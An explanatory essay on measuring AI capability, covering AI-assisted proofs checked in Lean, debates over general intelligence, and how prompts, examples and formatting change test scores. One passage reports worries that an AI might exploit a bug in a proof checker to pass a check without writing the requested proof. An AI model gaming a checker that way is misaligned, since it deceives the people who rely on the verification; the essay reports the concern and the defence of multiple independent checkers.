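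From there, Alpöge says, Claude far outpaced him. His example is Claude's proposal to chain together *theta lifts*, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum with X terms, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, each standing in for one of the repeated zeros. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

### Checking 17 million lines

The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to understand a proof to confirm it. Errors are still possible, and the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, took a day to check for them. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement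 of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, not an easier one with altered definitions. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof.

Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that such bugs became a serious worry during 2026, as AI models got very good at finding bugs and people found a number of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to, but he had just written a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. That checker was among those used on the Riemann proof. According to Aaronson, nobody has had to retract an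 AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one have been withdrawn.

Even with these checks, people have very little idea why the hypothesis is true. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well mathematicians have digested them, and puts this one last. There is no readable paper. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that the number was a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The real length is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge thinks most of it is unnecessary.

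The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this is disqualifying. They hold that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight, which the AI proofs so far have not done. Their definition captures much of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it is much weaker as an objection to the claim that Claude can solve hard problems, because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on whether readers understand its proof yet. If mathematicians condense the 60,000 pages to 200 in a few years, that won't change how capable Claude was in November 2026.

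### Two hardness assumptions and a cheapest network

Researchers have digested results in theoretical computer science more quickly. In the 3SUM problem, a program gets three lists of n numbers and must decide whether one number from each list can add up to zero. Trying every combination takes about n³ steps, and a simple method based on sorting takes about n². For decades nobody could improve on n² by more than logarithmic factors. In the 1990s Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars showed that a much faster method for any of a range of geometrical problems would also speed up 3SUM. Researchers came to assume that no method solves 3SUM in far fewer than n² steps. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, February 2026) still described this assumption as central to the field.

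The assumption about all-pairs shortest paths is similar. The task is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. Vassilevska Williams and Williams, in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, showed that if this problem or any of several others has an algorithm that takes n^(3−δ) steps for some fixed δ above zero, then all of them do.

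In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published algorithms that refute both assumptions. The algorithms lower the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995. An unreleased Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Vassilevska Williams had co-written both of the earlier papers.

These results won't make route planners faster. With a billion numbers in each list, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², and the saving reaches one half only when n is about 10^376, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The importance is theoretical. Many arguments that a problem can't be solved quickly relied on the 3SUM assumption and have now lost their support, though this alone doesn't give faster algorithms for those problems. The shortest-paths improvement does give faster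 algorithms for the other problems in its group, through equivalences that Vassilevska Williams and Williams proved.

The third case is older, dating from 1926, when Otakar Borůvka published a method for connecting a set of places by the cheapest possible network, now called a minimum spanning tree. Ideally, an algorithm's running time would grow only in proportion to the number of possible links. By 1995 there was an algorithm that achieved this by making some of its choices at random. Bernard Chazelle then came extremely close without randomness, but for decades nobody fully achieved it. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that reaches the ideal running time without randomness. They credit GPT-6.2 Astra with all the main ideas and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

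In both cases, people who knew the field analyzed the AI's argument and rewrote it in a simpler form, which is hard to do without understanding the proof. So these results seem to meet even De Toffoli and Duede's standard.

### From single successes to a success rate

Open problems avoid two common weaknesses of tests. A model can guess the right answer to about one in four multiple-choice questions, but it can't get through 17 million lines of checked reasoning by luck. It also can't recall an answer from its training text if none had been published. One verified solution is therefore better evidence that an ability exists than a high benchmark score.

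It is less clear whose ability the result shows. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced it alone. The AI needed months of guidance from a brilliant mathematician, as well as Lean and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that hundreds of people built over years. Medicine and business have nothing like that library, and no program can check a proposed merger the way Lean checks a proof. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was amazing but led to little outside chess.

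Marcus is right that Claude had a great deal of help, and the August attempt, with much less help, failed. But by November the field had also advanced, with the October result as an obvious stepping stone, and the model may have improved, so we can't isolate the effect of the help by comparing the two attempts. Other results needed far less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article in which Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Khanna and his colleagues also describe the human intellectual input to their algorithm as minimal.

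Marcus's point about checking is stronger. All of these results come from fields where an expert or a program can confirm beyond reasonable doubt that an argument is right, and models have been trained heavily on such tasks. A result about the distribution of primes doesn't imply that Claude can judge which finding in a report matters most, and models were bad at that in Epoch AI's test.

Selected successes also don't show how often a model succeeds. OpenAI's 377 results would mean a success rate of 38% if they came from 1,000 attempted problems, but under 2% if they came from 20,000.

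The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this suspicion than most. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concedes that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but points out that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Forecasters did not expect the result so soon. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s.

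Naming the problem beforehand prevents testers from picking it afterwards, but one success is still weak evidence of a high success rate. If a model tried one such problem and solved it, the result would rule out only success rates below 5% by the usual statistical standard, since a model with a 5% rate would succeed one time in 20. The freelance projects and Epoch AI's tasks are far less glamorous, but their testers fixed the list first and counted the failures, so their results give a success rate.

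### The case that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, before any of these proofs, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence at a human level. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth, judged by the standard of ordinary people. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either, or a humanlike way of thinking, because an intelligent alien might lack it. People infer one another's intelligence from what they say and do, and the article applies the same rule to machines.

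It sorts the evidence into three tiers.

| Tier | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Holding a conversation, passing school exams, simple reasoning |
| Expert level | Olympiad medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, complex programming, help with research |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary discoveries, and consistently beating leading experts across many fields |

The article argues that models had reached the first two tiers. It doesn't require the third for general intelligence, because almost no human has reached it, and people who haven't are still considered generally intelligent.

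Most of the disagreement is about what a model's behaviour shows about its other abilities. When a person solves doctoral problems in physics, we can safely assume they can do many other things, such as notice when a colleague is joking or count the mugs on a table. If Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's doubts about giving human tests to language models are justified, a model's expert-level results are evidence only of its ability to do those particular tasks. Someone who thinks the models are general can answer that the list of such tasks has become extremely long and includes games and robots that nobody prepared the models for. That answer gets stronger every year, but it relies on a count of tasks instead of an assumption about intelligence, so the tasks that models fail have to be counted too.

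Marcus takes the need for Alpöge's guidance as proof that AGI has not arrived, but it isn't proof under the definition in *Nature*. Doctoral students are generally intelligent even though they need supervisors, sometimes for years. The comparison with Deep Blue also leaves out breadth, which is the main point of that definition. Deep Blue could play only chess, while Fable 5.2 can write a game, draft a report and move a simulated robot, even if it does some of these badly.

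In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Ethan Mollick calls that model "jagged AGI", a compromise that keeps the term AGI but treats unevenness as a lasting feature. Someone deciding whether to hand over a particular job will probably find "jagged" more useful than "AGI".

The autumn's proofs bear mainly on the third tier, which requires both revolutionary discoveries and consistent superiority over leading experts in many fields. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can reasonably be called a revolutionary discovery, at least once mathematicians have extracted its ideas. But consistent superiority over experts depends on how often a model outperforms them. The best-scoring model on the freelance projects fell short of an ordinary paid freelancer on 59% of them, and Epoch AI's staff would have sent back everything they received.

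## What a failed test shows about ability

Epoch AI's graders found that six models did not produce acceptable work under Epoch AI's conditions. This doesn't show that the models were unable to, and the same doubt applies to any failed test. In July 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out, Gwern Branwen (2020) wrote that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", where sampling means having the model write text. One good answer shows that the model can give it, but a bad answer may be due to the prompt or the settings. Branwen concluded that "the failure was mine" when GPT-3 failed him, because he nearly always found a prompt and settings that eventually worked.

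A model's settings alone can make it fail a test every time. At a "temperature" of zero, a model always picks its most probable token, so if a wrong first word is slightly more probable than the right one, it will give the same wrong answer on every attempt. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that ranking several random attempts might still find the right answer almost every time.

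### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

The best-known example began when Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 an informal Turing test. It answered ordinary factual questions well. But when Lacker asked how many eyes the sun has, GPT-3 answered one, and when he asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. Critics circulated these answers as proof that the model was stupid.

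Nick Cammarata of OpenAI blamed the prompt for GPT-3's failure to reject nonsense questions. GPT-3 was a base model, and by his account it continued the conversation as the AI in it would, rather than aiming for correct answers. He added an introduction saying that the AI was brilliant and would answer normal questions but reply "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then began to reject such questions.

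*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger trial with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of its seven mistakes on sensible questions were about things it had no way of knowing, such as Larry Page's email password. Guessing by coin toss would sort at least 43 of the 51 questions correctly about once in three million tries.

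The other mistakes are more revealing. GPT-3 at first labeled "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. The tester noticed that both "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and got a correct answer. The score of 29 counts this question as a success. But GPT-3 kept labeling sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii as nonsense, apparently because they resembled the nonsense example about jumping to seventeen.

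The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. To check, Davis (2022) asked it odd but meaningful questions and allowed "I don't know" as a third reply. GPT-3 labeled the question of whether there are as many muses as planets as nonsense, and answered "I don't know" when asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Davis judged that it sorted the questions better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

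Davis's retest undermines the idea that GPT-3 could reliably recognize nonsense and only needed the right prompt. It doesn't show that the original conclusion was right, since a few lines of text had been enough to change Lacker's results. Branwen's reply that another prompt might have worked better also applies to Davis's negative result, but it has limited value as an argument because anyone can make it about any failure.

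Much stronger models still played along with nonsense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until late 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time on one benchmark. Claude models then began to push back more than 70% of the time. Arena, a site that compares AI models, attributes the change to particular training choices, since neither size nor longer reasoning explains it. However, the benchmark measures what models do by default, and a model that plays along may still be able to recognise nonsense when asked to.

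*DistressBench* (2026) measures this difference for messages to people in crisis. The testers paired each reply that had failed a criterion with one that met it, and asked the model that wrote the failed reply which was better. They then told the model the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it. In 85% of cases, weighted by the marks at stake, the model had not preferred the reply that met the criterion but could identify it once told the criterion. The model could not tell the replies apart in only 4.1% of cases. Recognising a good reply is easier than writing one, so this doesn't prove that the models could have written it. But these results make plain inability an unlikely explanation for most of the lost marks.

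### Competence and performance

Linguists faced this problem long before AI testers did. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, their knowledge of the language, from *performance*, how they use it. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" even though they know the past tense is "swam". They also get lost in sentences with several clauses packed inside one another, because they can't hold all the clauses in memory, even though they know the grammar. But an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin does lack knowledge of the language.

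The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers should interpret a machine's failures as carefully as psychologists interpret a baby's. Babies, he notes, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet in a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

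A fairer test can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to talk, but that might only be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee they named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language.

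Firestone recommends three adjustments for comparing people with machines. His examples come from networks that label pictures.

| Adjustment | Apparent difference | What happened after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Give the machine a human limit | Tiny changes to a picture fool networks but not people | Changes designed to fool networks that see through a model of the human retina also fooled people who saw the picture briefly |
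| Give people a machine's limit | Networks label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" | People who had to choose from the network's list of labels agreed with it more often than chance |
| Fit the task to each | As a picture is cropped, people suddenly stop recognising it, while networks decline gradually | With crops chosen to suit the networks, they also failed suddenly |

The one difference that remained was that nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone accepts this as a real deficit because neither poor eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain it. The result applies to those nine networks with that training and doesn't establish a deficit in neural networks in general.

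The distinction between competence and performance fits language models less neatly. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports an objection from the linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir that these models don't separate the two, or separate correct sentences from likely ones. A person's grammar and memory are plausibly separate, but a network's weights produce a single set of probabilities, and it is hard to say which part of those probabilities reflects competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid the problem by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition doesn't require a separate store of grammar, but researchers have to decide which conditions are ideal.

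### Unequal conditions

To get both verbs right in the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty," a reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys", ignoring the nouns in between. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got no introduction to the task.

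Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompt. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any tested on people. So the original comparison had measured familiarity with the task as well as grammar. A handful of examples could hardly have taught the models English verb agreement, and the people had practised too.

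A model can also fail because of the way it is questioned. To test whether it can tell that "every child has studied" is correct and "every child have studied" is not, a tester can ask which sentence is better and have it reply 1 or 2. The model must then also understand the question and match each sentence to a number. The tester can instead compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences, which requires no question. Because the sentences differ by only one word, this also partly addresses Fox and Katzir's worry about confusing correct sentences with likely ones.

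Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, made comparisons of this kind with 13 base models of 1 to 70 billion weights. For grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage, they compared asking the model with reading off its probabilities. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared writing an answer with choosing from a list. One trick question gives $13 as the price of a chair and a coat together, with the chair costing $10 more, and asks what the coat costs. (The tempting answer is $3, the right one $1.50.)

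The less demanding method generally gave better results, and it helped smaller models most. This effect of size was statistically significant in three of the four areas, but not for the trick questions. The size at which an ability seems to "emerge" therefore depends partly on how much else the test requires. Hu and Frank also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training, and the less demanding method revealed ability earlier.

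Giving a model a list of answers also makes guessing easier, so a higher score doesn't necessarily measure its ability more accurately. Hu and Frank argue that a good test removes demands unrelated to the ability, whether or not that makes the test easier. Reading a model's probabilities can also help test social reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can track someone's false belief. A base model that can't reply in the required format may still give the right ending a higher probability.

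Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a failure always reveals a missing ability. They complain that researchers question models' successes but seldom their failures. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which people's errors are treated as slips but a network must be nearly perfect. Another bias is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network can add if its procedure works for any numbers, even if that procedure is unfamiliar.

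### What it means for a model to try

Although failures can easily mislead, a model doesn't necessarily have an ability just because some prompt makes it succeed reliably. Harding and Sharadin (2024) show why in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* If the prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57, the answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the model can add.

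Their definition is that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it would reliably succeed if it tried. "Tried" implies no wish or effort. It means that producing a correct result is the best explanation of the output, and for many tasks this can be tested by changing the question:

- If a change alters the right answer, such as replacing 23 with 24, the output should change.
- If a change leaves the right answer alone, such as replacing "+" with "plus", the output should stay the same.

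The model told to output 57 would fail the first check. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 might happen to output 57, but it would fail the second. A model can pass both checks and still give the wrong answer. For example, if it answers 56, then answers 57 when 23 is changed to 24, it is adding incorrectly.

The GPT-3 trial includes some of these checks. GPT-3 rejected "What is the square root of banana?" and answered 4 when the tester replaced "banana" with "16", as it should if it was trying to spot nonsense. But it rejected "Where do rocks learn to play piano?" and still did so when the tester replaced "rocks" with "people". Similarity to an example seems to explain those rejections better. Under Lacker's original prompt, GPT-3 treated every question as one to answer, so by this definition it wasn't trying to spot nonsense, and those failures are little evidence about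 whether it could.

The definition also helps explain what elicitation changes. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples mostly get a model to attempt the right task, while step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it does. Safety training mainly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks, and may leave the ability in place. To compare two models fairly, they would give each the prompt that suits it best, because the same prompt can hinder one more than the other.

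The two checks don't work for some tasks. In translation, almost any change to the original text alters the right answer, so there may be no harmless change to test. A model might also be so thoroughly trained to refuse that no prompt could get it to try. The claim that it would succeed if it tried could then be true even though the model can't do the task in any useful sense. Harding and Sharadin consider also requiring that the model have some available action that would lead to success.

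A greater practical danger is that a tester who believes a model has an ability can dismiss every failure as the model not trying. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by having testers decide, before they see the results, how to judge whether the model tried. They also warn that success means less if the model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

### Prompts that supply the answer

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching his questioner, who unknowingly relaxed slightly when the taps reached the right number. If the questioner did not know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong, so his correct answers weren't evidence that he could do arithmetic.

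Machines find similar shortcuts. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that identified skin cancers partly by the rulers in the photographs, which were more common beside cancers than beside harmless growths. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays just as well when the lungs were covered. The danger is greater in elicitation, because someone who rewrites a prompt until the model succeeds may gradually write the answer into the prompt.

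The size of a hint can be measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. Suppose a question has 1,024 equally likely answers. Since 1,024 is 2^10, finding the right one takes 10 bits of information. If the prompt contains a hint that rules out all but four, it supplies

log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits,

and the model needs to find only the remaining two. A model that knows nothing will now be right 25% of the time, compared with about 0.1% before. A score of 25% after the hint is therefore no evidence of ability, however impressive the rise looks. A score of 90% would show that the model contributed something, but only in choosing among four answers.

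When someone else picks the correct answer from a model's repeated attempts, that choice also supplies information. With the hint, ten blind guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Without it, about 3,000 guesses are needed for a 95% chance. A tester who compares 1,024 different attempts with the answer key and keeps the correct one may have supplied all 10 bits. A checking program can do the same in practical use. That may be acceptable, but the success then belongs to the model and checker together.

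Branwen's principle works much better for long answers than for short ones. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores the question and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would occasionally produce the right one-word answer, but its chance of writing one particular 20-token sentence is about 1 in 10^94. Even a long answer isn't evidence of ability, though, if the model copied it from its prompt.

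*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) uses a modern equivalent of Pfungst's method of changing what the questioner knows. It gives models the same multiple-choice question with a neutral prompt and with hints that name a right or a wrong option. If a model follows both kinds of hint, its better score with the right one shows deference, not knowledge. The hints in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) include a professor's opinion, a tick beside one option, and a comment marking the correct answer as something the model should not see.

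Another safeguard is to settle the prompt before choosing the questions. A short instruction can explain a task, but it can't contain the answers to a thousand questions not yet chosen. The nonsense prompt mostly meets this standard, because it didn't specify which new questions were nonsense. The exception is the hard-drive question, which the tester saw GPT-3 fail and then asked again with a changed prompt.

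### When repeated failure is good evidence

How strongly a failed test counts against an ability depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task. If the test reveals the ability 90% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers that chance to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If the test reveals it only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 47%. Most arguments about failed tests are disagreements about this detection rate, which few testers measure.

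Testers can estimate how often a method finds an ability that is present by trying it on a system known to have that ability. This could be another model, or one in which researchers have planted a hidden ability. If the method finds the ability there, its failure on a different system is stronger evidence that the ability is absent.

Testers should also remove obstacles one at a time. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models letter puzzles based on a scrambled alphabet, performance dropped, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles also required counting letters, which the models did badly. Giving the models the counts might settle the disagreement. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses this approach, comparing a model's normal score with its score when given the correct results of the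 earlier steps. If the score rises from 20% to 80%, those steps caused most of the failures. If it rises only to 25%, the model probably can't do the final step either.

A few attempts with very different methods are more informative than many attempts with one prompt. If a model never succeeds in 3,000 independent attempts, its success rate with that prompt is probably below 0.1%. But another prompt could have a much higher rate, and ten rewordings that all require counting may all fail for that same reason. Failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability when it is clearly attempting the task, has everything it needs, and isn't helped by worked examples, tools or some further training, and when reading its probabilities directly doesn't reveal the ability either.

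Published failures seldom meet these conditions. *Frontier Lag* identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested a model that scored about 10 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best one available, which is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Nobody repeated the tests on newer models, so we don't know whether those would have failed too.

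Sceptics object that if every failure might be due to a bad prompt, the claim that an ability is "not yet elicited" can never be refuted. They are right when the claim has no limits, because nobody can try every possible prompt. For the same reason, no number of failures could establish the opposite claim, that a model can't do something under any conditions.

Both claims become testable once they set limits on the prompt and the search for it. For example, a tester might predict that no prompt of under 500 words that a skilled person could find in a week will get a model above 20% on a new set of puzzles, unless the prompt gives away the answers. One successful prompt would refute this, and a competent search that found none would support it. Someone who still believed the model had the ability would then have to say what extra help would reveal it. The more help they ask for, the less their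 claim differs from saying that the model could learn the task. Measuring where revealing an ability becomes teaching it requires experiments with further training.

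## Experiments on wording, examples and framing

To measure how much a prompt matters, a researcher keeps the model and the questions fixed and changes one feature of the prompt, such as its wording, its worked examples or its punctuation. Any change in the score beyond what chance would produce must then come from that feature. A researcher who picks the best of many prompts also has to test it on new questions, because its score on the questions used to pick it is usually too high.

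### Choosing a prompt fairly

Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt's true accuracy on such questions is 50%. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. A tester who reports that score without retesting the prompt will claim a nine-point gain that would disappear on new questions.

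The AI Security Institute's protocol guards against this by preventing any leakage between the questions used for tuning and those used for the final result. Its researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They fix any obvious failures, then try the prompting techniques that might raise the score. They also report failed attempts, so that colleagues don't repeat them and readers can see how many other prompts the best one was compared with.

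*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that testers experiment by hand on two to five questions, tune the prompt on 70 to 80%, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% unseen until the end. The document, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes tuning on the final questions as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. But with a test of 400 questions, this division leaves only about 100 for the final score, too few to detect a gain of two or three points.

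Such rules are new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US government draft open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The best-known prompting experiments are several years older and did not always follow these rules.

### Worked examples with the working shown

Brown and colleagues' prompts for GPT-3 typically gave example questions with only the answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the steps leading to each answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. Instead of just giving the answer, 11, the prompt first works out that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. After eight such examples, a large model also writes out steps for the next problem, which are called its *chain of thought*.

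Wei and colleagues tested three variations on two large Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, to find out what caused the improvement. Having the models write only an equation before the answer helped little on the school word problems of GSM8K. The second variation had them write a row of dots as long as the equation, to test whether producing more tokens was enough. The third had them give the reasoning after the answer, to test whether the examples merely reminded them of relevant knowledge. Neither the dots nor the reasoning after the answer worked noticeably better than the ordinary prompt, so the written steps themselves seem to have helped.

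Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found that the steps were sound in all but two, which had reached the right answer by luck. They also had three people independently write the working for the prompt's examples, and every version beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model could do this without any examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then added a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get a final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a descendant of GPT-3 on two sets of arithmetic word problems.

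| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |

PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, improved by a similar amount. It scored 17.9% on GSM8K when the examples it was given showed only answers, and 56.9% when they also showed the working.

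Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" did best, narrowly ahead of "First," at 77.3%. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%. Phrases that encouraged reasoning all helped, though by very different amounts. The best phrase's narrow lead may be luck, because the researchers compared the phrases on a test whose results they also reported. But luck can't explain its gain of 61 points over the bare question, and it also worked on other tests and on PaLM.

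A weak baseline can make a prompt look much better than it is. On StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step phrase seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model with the lower score probably often failed to give a usable yes or no. When Kojima and colleagues ended both prompts with "The answer is", the bare question scored 54.3% and the step-by-step version 52.3%, so the apparent gain came entirely from how they extracted the answer. On a task about coins that people flip or leave alone, the same change raised the baseline from 12.8% to 53.8%, but the step-by-step version still scored 87.8%.

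Examples also help partly by showing the form an answer should take. Kojima and colleagues put worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense before algebra questions that were also multiple-choice. The score rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, more than half the gain from proper algebra examples. Before MultiArith problems, which need a number as the answer, the same examples raised the score only from 17.7% to 27.0%, while proper examples raised it to 88.2%.

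Researchers soon had programs search for better prompts. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports that one such search found a longer phrase about working the problem out step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". The new phrase raised the MultiArith score from 78.7% to 82.0% and the GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%. These gains were small compared with the gain from getting the model to write out steps at all.

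### Spacing, punctuation and order

Even small formatting changes, such as a missing space, can lower a model's score. This is more surprising than the effect of asking for steps, which changes what the model does. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options, and kept the examples and their order fixed. They tried ten random formats for each of 53 tasks and recorded the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 points, but LLaMA-2-13B had a gap of 76 points on one task.

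Some of this is chance. With 1,000 questions, ten equally good formats would show a gap of up to about five points if their mistakes were unrelated. But chance can't explain gaps of 76 points. Sclar and colleagues found that gaps remained even with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a median gap of 6.4 points across 320 formats.

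A format that suited one model often did not suit another, which makes rankings unreliable. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points in another. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores across plausible formats.

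The order of the examples can matter just as much. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights that had to label film reviews as positive or negative after seeing one example of each. It was right 88.5% of the time when the negative example came first, but only 51.3% of the time, about as often as by guessing, when the positive one came first. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found the same problem in models of every size they tried in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), and an order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another.

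The small GPT-3 model could tell good reviews from bad ones, so the score of 51.3% greatly understates its capability. But someone who used the model with the wrong order would have got useless labels and might never have known why. The best score across prompts is therefore a better guide to what a model can do, but the range of scores better indicates how far people can rely on it.

Whether all models should get the same prompt therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to always mark answers by the same criteria, but to adapt the prompt to each model when they want to know what it can do.

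### Prompts that change the scaling curve

Prompts can also change how much a larger model improves on a smaller one. In Web of Lies, one of the hard BIG-bench tasks, people each say whether someone else is lying, and the model must work out whether the last person tells the truth. In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave this task to PaLM models of several sizes. With ordinary examples, every size scored about 50%, no better than guessing. With examples that showed the reasoning, scores rose from about 45% for the smallest model to nearly 100% for the largest. Extrapolating from the first set of results would have led to the wrong prediction that models of any size would fail.

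Wei and colleagues saw the same change on other reasoning tests, and concluded that ordinary prompts give only a lower bound on what large models can do. But the new prompt helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than before. A researcher who tried only the old prompt would have wrongly concluded that size didn't help, and one who tried the new prompt only on small models would have missed that writing out steps helps large ones.

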